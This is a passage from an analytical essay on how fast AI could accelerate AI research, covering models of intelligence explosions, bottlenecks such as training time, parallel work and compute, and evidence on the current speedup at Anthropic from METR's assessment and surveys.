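Finally, the company could shorten the training run. If researchers find a way to train a model with half the computing power, they can train a smarter model in the same time or an equally smart one in half the time. Forethought's central guess is that, after full automation, software has to double about five times before research goes twice as fast. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training has to take half as long too. That takes one more doubling, so the company needs six instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer.

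Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate quickly. In the 17-month example, research goes twice as fast after only about 2.6 doublings. If retraining raises that number to about 3.6, research takes about 23 months instead of 17 to reach ten times its original pace.

This calculation assumes that training runs get shorter as research speeds up. If full automation arrives suddenly, the company may still be using long training runs while its software improves ten times as fast as today. Forethought built simple spreadsheet models of this case and calculated how long software quality would take to reach infinity:

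| Software doublings before research goes twice as fast | Without retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long but doesn't prevent the acceleration. However, in these models the AI system is retrained continuously and the time needed for a better system can shrink towards zero, whereas real training runs probably have a minimum length.

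### Generation time

A company has to finish a better AI system before that system can help with the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the calendar time for one round of this feedback loop the generation time, and works out what happens when it has a minimum. Most models of self-improvement instead assume that capability feeds back continuously. Ord compares the loop to audio feedback between a microphone and a speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second. Steps that short hardly matter, but a round of AI development can take months or years.

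Ord describes the loop with two lists of numbers. $A_n$ is the capability of the AI system after $n$ rounds, and $T_n$ is how long the $n$th round takes. If a system of capability $A$ adds $f(A)$ in the next round, then

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n) \qquad\qquad t_n = T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_n$$

where $t_n$ is the date on which the $n$th round ends. He calls this a time-embedded difference equation.

When capability improves in steps of fixed length, it can grow extremely fast but is finite at every date. Suppose that capability starts at 1, each round adds the square of the current capability, and every round takes six months. Capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million after two and a half years. The corresponding continuous equation, $dA/dt = A^2$ with time measured in rounds, reaches infinity after only six months, when the company that improves in steps has just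 finished its first round and doubled its capability.

#### When growth reaches infinity

Ord's main theorem gives the exact conditions for a vertical asymptote, a date by which capability passes every finite level. Growth has one if and only if both of these hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total: $\sum T_n < \infty$.
- The gains in capability add up to infinity: $\sum \Delta A_n = \infty$.

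The proof has two cases. If the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds fit in before a certain date, and together they take capability past every level. If the generation times add up to infinity, capability is still finite at any given date, because only finitely many rounds fit in before it and each adds a finite amount.

Yudkowsky's series of doublings, each taking half as long as the last, satisfies both conditions. But capability would also reach infinity after the same four years if each round added only a fixed amount. Ord concludes that a vertical asymptote depends mostly on the rounds getting shorter, and very little on the gains getting larger.

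The theorem is less useful for telling which kinds of growth are alarming. Ord compares two loops. In the first, the $n$th round takes $1/n$ years and multiplies capability, $A$, by $2^A$. In the second, the $n$th round takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years and adds $1/n$ to capability. Only the second has an asymptote, because the lengths of its rounds add up to a finite total. That total is about 100 years, and capability rises by only about 14 units in the first 13 years. The first loop has no asymptote, but its capability starts at 1 and passes $10^{600}$ in just over two years.

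Also, no measurement over a limited period can show whether growth will reach infinity. The theorem depends on how the loop behaves in the long run, and faster growth later can make up for slow growth in one stretch. Ord gives the example of a capability growing by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, capability would still be finite at every date, though many people would take it as a sign of growth towards an asymptote.

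Ord's $r$ is the exponent in $dA/dt = kA^r$, which equals $1 + \lambda - \beta$ in the notation of Chan and colleagues, whereas Forethought's $r$ is the ratio $\lambda/\beta$. Both are above 1 in the same cases, when $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. With $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, both happen to be about 1.39. Halving $\lambda$ and $\beta$ would leave the ratio unchanged but lower Ord's exponent to about 1.20.

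#### From human speed to machine speed

Ord doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvement loops can take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting its own scaffold, the program that manages its prompts and tools. Others take months, such as designing a better pretraining process, or decades, such as inventing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. The fast loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements unless the slower ones keep up.

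If generation time has a floor and each round improves capability by a constant factor, Ord expects growth to go through four phases. At first people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed. Then AI systems take over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth accelerates. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, now at machine speed. Eventually capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

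Yudkowsky's series shows how the floor limits the multiplier. Suppose no round can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. The multiplier rises from 1x to 24x in just under four years and then stays there. With a floor of three months, it would stop at 8x. In general, if the gain per round is constant, the highest multiplier is the length of the first round divided by the length of the shortest possible round.

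*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds a related limit with a different model. The model uses the ratio of the extra research productivity that an improvement brings to the amount by which it makes further progress harder. This ratio works like the reproduction number of a disease. If it is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. More researchers and computing power can speed up this growth, but the effects can multiply by at most the ratio in each cycle. With a ratio of 1.5, they can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year if a cycle takes six months, or about fivefold if it takes three.

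None of this makes fast progress unlikely. Hardly anyone expected AI systems to become infinitely capable, so ruling out an asymptote changes fewer forecasts than it might seem. Growth could also keep accelerating, even with a fixed generation time, if each round brought larger gains than the one before. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speedup would fit a decade of human-only progress into each year.

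### Work that more researchers can't share

Forecasts of very fast progress usually rely on running enormous numbers of AI researchers at once. In the equation that Chan and colleagues use, doubling research labour multiplies the pace of progress by $2^\lambda$, no matter how many researchers there already are. With their $\lambda$ of 1.40, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 250 million times as fast, so a year's progress would take an eighth of a second. Even with a $\lambda$ of 0.5, which implies strongly diminishing returns, progress would be a thousand times as fast, and a year's progress would take less than nine hours.

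In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this kind of extrapolation implausible. He imagines engineers at a robot factory trying to produce robots more quickly or cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably several times over, and some of these steps have to wait for others.

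More researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful parts, do them at the same time and combine the results. If two teams do identical work, the second team's results are almost worthless. Ordinary production is different, because two identical factories make twice as many robots as one.

Trammell finds two obstacles to this in AI research:

- Experiments have serial depth. A training run is partly a long chain of calculations in which each has to wait for earlier ones. With more chips, a company can run more experiments side by side, but it needs better technology, such as faster chips, to finish each one sooner.
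- Researchers have to coordinate. A million AI researchers are useful only if they pursue different ideas, learn from each other's results and combine their work. This is harder if they all think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

He uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever lets more researchers work together. His example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. In his model, the effective amount of research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them in parallel. If a company has a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 10,000, the other 990,000 add nothing.

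What happens after AI systems take over research then depends on how quickly this technology improves:

| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens to progress |
| --- | --- |
| At least as fast as the amount of research labour grows | It accelerates as in the standard models |
| Faster than the technology that the research is meant to improve, but slower than research labour grows | It still accelerates, but more slowly |
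| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | It may settle at a higher growth rate without accelerating indefinitely |

This weakens the usual argument from historical data. If AI algorithms have improved faster than the amount of research behind them has grown, standard models predict an explosion after full automation. Trammell thinks the technology for dividing work among researchers has so far kept up with their number, so past data are weak evidence of what would happen if that number suddenly grew a thousandfold.

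*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) takes a more extreme position, arguing that routine engineering is easy to divide among many AI systems but that new insights are fundamentally serial, so extra copies don't help at all. Even then, research could speed up a lot in calendar time, because a system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could fit a year of insights into a few days. The takeoff would still be slow when measured in the AI system's own time.

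Faster thinking is therefore one way around the limit, and Trammell mentions others. Each AI researcher could become more intelligent and better at judging which ideas are worth trying. Developers could make AI researchers more varied than any human team, though today's copies of a model are much too similar. AI researchers can also share code and experiment logs immediately, and new ones need no training before they start. Trammell expects that moving from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together, followed by a slower rise that depends on research.

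He still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. His main claim is that the timing depends on how many AI agents can work on a problem before additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, a number that researchers have barely studied. To measure it, he suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for the same length of time. The experiment would also test whether better coordination tools raise that number.

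### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and software progress alone doesn't produce more chips. Whether this limits research depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, companies use about $\sigma$% more of it per researcher. A company with plenty of researchers can make do with few chips if $\sigma$ is above 1, because the two are then substitutes. If $\sigma$ is below 1, they are complements, and each is of limited use without the other.

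If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is one half, effective research effort is a weighted harmonic mean of the two, as in Amdahl's law. If the two start out equally important and computing power stays fixed, even infinitely many researchers would only double the effective effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this implies for a company that has automated its research but has a fixed number of chips. In the notation of Chan and colleagues, the condition for explosive growth is:

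| Elasticity | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| $\sigma > 1$ | $\lambda > \beta$ |
| $\sigma = 1$ | labour's share of research effort $\times\ \lambda > \beta$ |
| $\sigma < 1$ | $\beta < 0$ |

The top row is the same condition as before, $r$ above 1, and the estimates of 1.40 and 1.01 both satisfy it. They satisfy the middle condition only if labour's share is above 72%, but Redwood Research's formula gives 55%. They fall far short of the bottom condition, which requires ideas to get easier to find as research advances. If that were true, a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

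#### Two estimates from the same data

The estimate of $\sigma$ uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It is based on how computing power per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages.

The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which makes labour and computing power strong substitutes. But this version assumes that a given amount of computing power is equally useful however large the leading models are. If researchers have to test their ideas on something close to a leading model, they need more computing power as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which counts how many experiments of nearly that size a company can afford, and the estimate fell to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable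 from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two versions give different results from the same spending because they use different prices for computing. Over the period, AI companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing and a shrinking share on wages. The first version uses the price of a unit of computing power, which was falling fast relative to wages, so in that version companies were switching to the cheaper input. The second uses the price of an experiment nearly as large as the companies' models, which rose faster than wages because the models were growing so quickly. In that version, companies spent a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

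The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing for most companies and years, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments a company can run constant, and that number is one of the two inputs in the second version. They warn that the second version's estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

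Even the figure for 2024 is in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs 10%. An error in this ratio wouldn't affect the estimates of $\sigma$ if the ratio had stayed constant, but it would if the ratio had changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, as a cheap way to learn more.

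The strongest objection to the computing limit is that researchers may learn to need less computing. If tests at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted how a method would work in a leading model, a company could run a thousand of them with the computing needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for this in their second version but keep it fixed, so they assume that AI researchers get no better than people at learning from small tests. If AI researchers did get better, the same chips would support a growing number of useful experiments. Small tests wouldn't work for methods whose benefits appear only in large models.

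#### The part of progress that comes from hardware

Computing power also affects overall progress more directly, because faster software research doesn't speed up the delivery of chips by much. If half of past progress came from hardware growth and software research becomes ten times as fast, overall progress goes at

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = 5.5$$

times its former pace. The half is only a round number. According to the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, while software has reduced the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 10 a year. On a logarithmic scale, software then accounts for roughly 40% to 60% of the growth in effective compute, and a tenfold software pace gives between about 4.8x and 6.4x overall.

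Unlike a fixed training run, slow hardware growth doesn't cap the speedup, because the contributions of hardware and software to progress add together. If each contributes half of today's progress, making software research 100 times as fast would make overall progress 50.5 times as fast, even with no speedup in hardware.

### Caps and delays

A limit caps the progress multiplier if it stays below some value no matter how much research labour the company adds. Otherwise the limit only delays the rise. Most of the proposed limits could do either:

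| Limit | Caps the multiplier if | Only delays its rise if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training runs and generation time | Rounds can't get shorter and gains per round can't grow | Training gets cheaper, or each round brings larger gains |
| Parallel work | The technology for sharing out work improves too slowly | That technology improves quickly, even if it lags behind the number of researchers |
| Computing power for experiments | It is a complement to labour and the number of chips is fixed | It is a substitute for labour, or small tests become more informative |

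The share of progress that comes from hardware only reduces the multiplier. A lack of good data would probably only delay progress too. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that AI companies improve their training data by drawing on human work, such as expert-written examples. Once AI systems are better than the experts, they will have to produce better data than any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it, partly because AI systems can already produce superhuman data by practising on tasks and learning from the results.

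Progress could also speed up for a while and then slow down again, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and that AI systems are good at improving only one of them. Progress is fast at first, but even if AI systems reduce the computing power for that process to zero, training still needs half as much as before. Further progress then depends on the other process. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If code already uses the chips at 50% efficiency, nobody can improve its efficiency by more than a factor of two.

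How high a cap is matters more for the calendar than whether one exists. If research can go at most twice as fast as before, governments used to the old pace have half as long to react, which is an inconvenient but familiar problem. A cap of 24x would still allow two years of progress every month. Caps can also rise. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so even if labour and computing power are strict complements, a company with a constant share of the chips can do more than three times as much research each year as in the year before.

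## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

In October 2026, AI progress at Anthropic was probably about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. This estimate builds on an outside investigation and could easily be off by 0.5 or more. Anthropic's engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, and members of its staff informally put their own speedup at about 12x. The gap between these figures and the 1.7x estimate is less surprising given that code and labour are inputs to research, while 1.7x is the speedup in overall progress.

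### Code and research tasks

In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude AI models wrote over 90% of the code its staff contributed in September. The 45x figure, from the same filing, covers the third quarter. For the second quarter, Anthropic had reported only an eightfold increase relative to 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called even the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and ignores the quality.

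The share of code that AI writes doesn't by itself measure how much AI is speeding up research. Suppose an engineer used to write a thousand lines a week, and AI now writes 90% of the code. AI could be writing 900 of the same thousand lines, which saves her some typing, or she could still be writing her thousand while AI adds another 9,000, which gives the company ten times as much code.

Anthropic also publishes results on particular tasks. Tom's Hardware reported that on the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Real training runs can't speed up nearly that much if their code already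 uses the chips fairly efficiently.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. This estimate, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, is the closest the company has come to measuring research itself. If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of about 1.35x. The actual speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with the other 74%, or lower, because the work it leads still takes time and supervision.

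### From code to progress

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what an eightfold increase in code implies about researchers' total output. He assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025, and applied several standard economic models, all of which gave a labour uplift of more than 2x from coding agents alone. The conclusion is his own, and others at METR disagree with it.

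The result depends on how well code can replace other kinds of work. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and the other half reading, thinking and talking to each other. If every useful piece of code needs a fixed amount of this other work, even infinitely fast coding can only double both their useful code and what they get done overall. On this assumption, if they wrote eight times as much code, most of the extra code would have to be nearly worthless.

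If code can partly replace other work, extra code raises output more. For example, a researcher might run ten quick experiments instead of spending a week deciding which one to run. In a simple model of this, output is the square root of the product of code and other work. With eight times as much code and the same other work, output rises by a factor of $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8.

A commenter replying to Kwa on the forum LessWrong suggests that the extra code may be worth less than this. Their team can now test more product ideas, and test them faster, but finds good ones about as often as before.

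The 2.8x figure measures the uplift to labour, not to overall progress. The table below uses the square-root model to convert code uplift into labour uplift, then Redwood Research's formula to convert labour uplift into progress, assuming that two thirds of ordinary progress comes from software.

| Increase in code | Labour uplift | Software progress | Overall progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
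| 8x | 2.8x | 1.8x | 1.5x |
| 45x | 6.7x | 2.8x | 2.2x |

Between the two rows, the amount of code rises more than fivefold, but overall progress rises by less than 50%. The numbers in the last column are probably too high, because the calculation counts each new line of code as equal in value to an old one. They are still much closer to METR's findings than one might expect from the code figures.

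### Surveys and trials

Another approach is to ask researchers how much AI helps them. When Anthropic surveyed its staff in April 2026, the geometric mean of their answers, which gives a few enormous answers less weight than an ordinary average does, was about 4x. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that staff were really getting a 4x serial uplift. By November, according to Cotra, informal reports from Anthropic staff had reached about 12x. Under Redwood Research's formula, multiplying labour by 12 would make overall progress nearly three times as fast, which is at the upper end of what METR considers possible.

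Surveys like these have several problems. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier one, which Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but mostly because of other evidence.

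A broader survey by METR (2026) found much smaller gains. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own employees gave the lowest answers of any group, and METR suspects that these employees had its earlier findings in mind. A first look at some respondents' public work suggested that the highest answers were too high.

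The most famous of those findings comes from METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI tools allowed for some tasks and forbidden for others. The tools made them about 19% slower, but they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Models are now far better, so the slowdown is mainly of historical interest, but the gap between what the developers believed and what the trial measured is still a reason to distrust surveys.

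METR's later experiments found speedups of between 1.04x and 1.2x. These are probably too low, because developers could choose not to submit tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and AI is likely to help most with those tasks. This problem gets worse as AI becomes more useful. METR (2026) suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more developers would accept working without AI.

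Trials and surveys therefore probably err in opposite directions. They also study different people. The trials recruited outside developers who used public tools, while Anthropic's researchers have models the company hasn't released. So uplift at Anthropic could plausibly be several times what METR's trials found.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence about progress itself comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time people spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Anthropic didn't pay METR but let the team use its models for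 free.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR was very unsure about the size of the increase, and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3x or 3x.

The public part of the argument relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number so that people can compare models over a longer period than any one benchmark covers. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's best models have risen by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 points a year before. The newer trend is 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In terms of effective research time, Anthropic made almost two years of progress between October 2025 and October 2026.

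The interval covers only statistical noise within one analysis. When METR analysed the scores in other reasonable ways, it got estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. The estimate fell to 1.4x when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Only the first explanation would mean that the acceleration at Anthropic was smaller than it looks.

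#### The redacted evidence

METR could not publish all of its evidence because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR disclosed that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

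This makes the 1.9x figure hard to interpret. METR saw stronger evidence than the public has and still concluded "around twice", which gives readers some reason to trust the number more than the public data alone would justify. But METR also cautioned that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. People outside the two organizations can't check whether they combined it well.

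Bot Mutiny lists other disclosures METR made about the process. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to AI companies if it criticised redactions.

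Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because models were scoring too close to the maximum on its most concrete tests for the tests to register further improvement. The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that its central estimate was just below 2, and that METR calculated from the report's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97x. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks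 from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Progress at Anthropic could have sped up for reasons unrelated to AI, such as hiring or a lucky run of ideas. METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

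Lifland and colleagues turn these numbers into a multiplier for AI alone. A pace of 1.9x is 0.9 above the old pace, and 80% of that is due to AI, so

$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.72$$

or about 1.7x. One could also argue that AI and the other causes multiply each other, in which case AI's contribution would be $1.9^{0.8}$, or 1.67x. The difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the inputs:

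| Overall pace at Anthropic | If AI causes half of the increase | If AI causes 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4x (METR's estimate with all developers' models) | 1.20x | 1.32x |
| 1.9x (METR's main estimate) | 1.45x | 1.72x |
| 2.8x (top of the 95% interval) | 1.90x | 2.44x |

The calculation also combines figures for different periods. The 1.9x is an average since October 2025, whereas the 80% applies to the acceleration when METR made its assessment in October 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. If AI's contribution grew during 2026, it was below 1.7x for much of the year and may have been above 1.7x by October, which a straight line through one year of scores can't show.

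Either way, the number surprised professional forecasters. In forecasts Lifland and colleagues had published less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive model put the chance of a speedup this large by November 2026 at less than 4%. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, because Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x about six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5.

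#### The labour uplift this would require

By Redwood Research's formula, making overall progress 1.7 times as fast requires a labour uplift of a little under 4x. Anthropic's staff reported about the same uplift in April, and Redwood Research considered it very unlikely at the time.

Cotra arrives at about 10x for a full doubling of overall progress. She reasons that:

- If overall progress doubles because of software alone, software progress has to go perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.
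- If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows only as fast as before. So the uplift has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace, and after several months it may need to be around 10x.

Redwood Research's formula gives 5.3x for the same doubling, mostly because it leaves out the last step. Cotra's result is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff report, and she considers the match surprisingly good. The match would be stronger evidence if past staff estimates had been more accurate.

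An uplift of 10x can still depend on human researchers. METR found that AI couldn't yet make major advances in the most important parts of model training without human involvement, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that it could do so soon. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of individual bottlenecks.

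### A jump or a steeper slope

The newer trend in AECI covers only about a year, and a few unusual models could produce most of it. The obvious candidate is Mythos, part of a new and larger family of Anthropic models. Mowshowitz writes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that ability jumped once, with Mythos, and that the rate of progress was the same before and after. A single jump would raise the year's average slope even if research had not sped up. But Mowshowitz thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out, because they keep rising too quickly after the jump.

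dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways to see how well it fits different explanations. A jump alone doesn't fit, but a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the one before Mythos fits quite well. If AI caused 80% of this smaller increase, its contribution would be about 1.5x instead of 1.7x. dprkay also points out that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and score within two points of them, so they are probably different versions of the same underlying models. In that case the graph contains fewer independent observations than it seems to.

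By the chain rule, even a lasting increase in a calendar curve's slope can come either from faster research or from each year's worth of research adding more capability. An unusually good training method would have the second effect. METR considered this kind of explanation when it guessed that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, but its reasons for the guess are redacted.

A trend can also steepen because of how people combine the data. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing at 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic at 10x, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. AECI scores for a single company avoid this problem, but industry-wide trends may not.

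### Time horizons

METR's other main measure of progress is the time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

METR's original estimate was one doubling every seven months, so the new trend is about 1.9 times as fast. METR found the same ratio for AECI, but the two results don't necessarily confirm each other, because most of the change in time horizons happened too early for AI research assistance to explain it. The research organisation Epoch AI found that progress on the time-horizon measure had already sped up by 40% in October 2024. Progress on Epoch's own capabilities index sped up by 90% in April 2024.

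Epoch AI tested several possible curves on held-out data and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models. Companies train these models, by rewarding correct answers, to work through a problem step by step before answering. AI systems contributed little to AI research when this acceleration happened, so the pace of progress nearly doubled once before for a reason other than AI speeding up research. METR's baseline period starts in March 2024 and already includes almost all of the faster progress that followed, so the earlier acceleration can't explain the 1.9x. But a new training method could have had a similar effect in late 2025.

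By early 2026, METR had revised its estimates. *METR Time Horizons* put the new pace at ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, the same figure METR reported in November 2026. On this measure, progress was very fast throughout 2026 but didn't clearly speed up during the year. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown. It argued that companies had been quickly increasing the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind reasoning models, and that the boost from this would be temporary because the share can't keep rising forever. It expected the slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, but this hadn't happened by November 2026.

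Estimates of time horizons may be too noisy to detect a change from within one year. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than double the five hours of the model released two and a half months before it, and she decided that her forecast had been much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). But the 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tests contained very few tasks that long. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her original guess, although METR measured it on different tasks and only for public models.

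AECI and time horizons both mostly cover tasks whose answers a computer can check. Companies can train models directly on such tasks, so progress on them may be faster than progress on the rest of a researcher's job. The November report also included tasks that require more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If researchers still have to supply most of the judgment about what to work on, a doubling of progress on checkable tasks overstates how much research as a whole has sped up.

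## How many years of progress could fit into one?

AI's contribution of about 1.7x lets Anthropic fit roughly a year and eight months of progress into one year. How far that number could rise depends on when AI systems will be able to do all of AI research and how much faster research will go once they do. People often discuss these two questions together, but someone could expect full automation in 2027 and think it will only triple the pace, or expect it in 2045 and think a decade of progress will follow within a few months.

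### The year after full automation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates what happens after a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. It doesn't predict when this will happen. The company's research labour grows 900-fold, and the simulation assumes that its stock of chips stays the same and that nobody pauses the work to check whether it is safe or legal. The company's progress then depends mainly on the initial speed-up, on $r$, and on how far software is from its physical limits.

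For the initial speed-up, Forethought's simplest estimate treats the number of researchers and their speed separately:

$$30^{0.3} \times 30^{0.5} \approx 2.8 \times 5.5 \approx 15$$

The exponent of 0.5 reflects labour's share of research effort, with computing power making up the rest. The exponent for the number of researchers is lower because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Five AI researchers gave survey answers that imply a software speed-up of about 10x, or 28x when they estimated each source of the speed-up separately. Forethought estimates a range of 2x to 32x, with a median of 8x. It chose fairly low numbers partly because weaker AI systems will have found many of the easier improvements before full automation arrives.

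Whether progress accelerates after that depends on $r$, which Forethought puts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

Software can't improve forever, though. By one estimate, a person's lifetime of learning takes about $10^{24}$ computing operations, and Forethought supposes that training the first fully automated AI researchers will take about $10^{28}$. Allowing for error, software could become between a hundred and a million times as efficient before it matched human learning. Forethought guesses that another four to ten factors of ten are possible after that, because people learn from little data, much of it irrelevant to their work, and with brains that evolved under tight physical constraints. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the total of 6 to 16 factors of ten equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. This estimate is the most uncertain of the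 three inputs.

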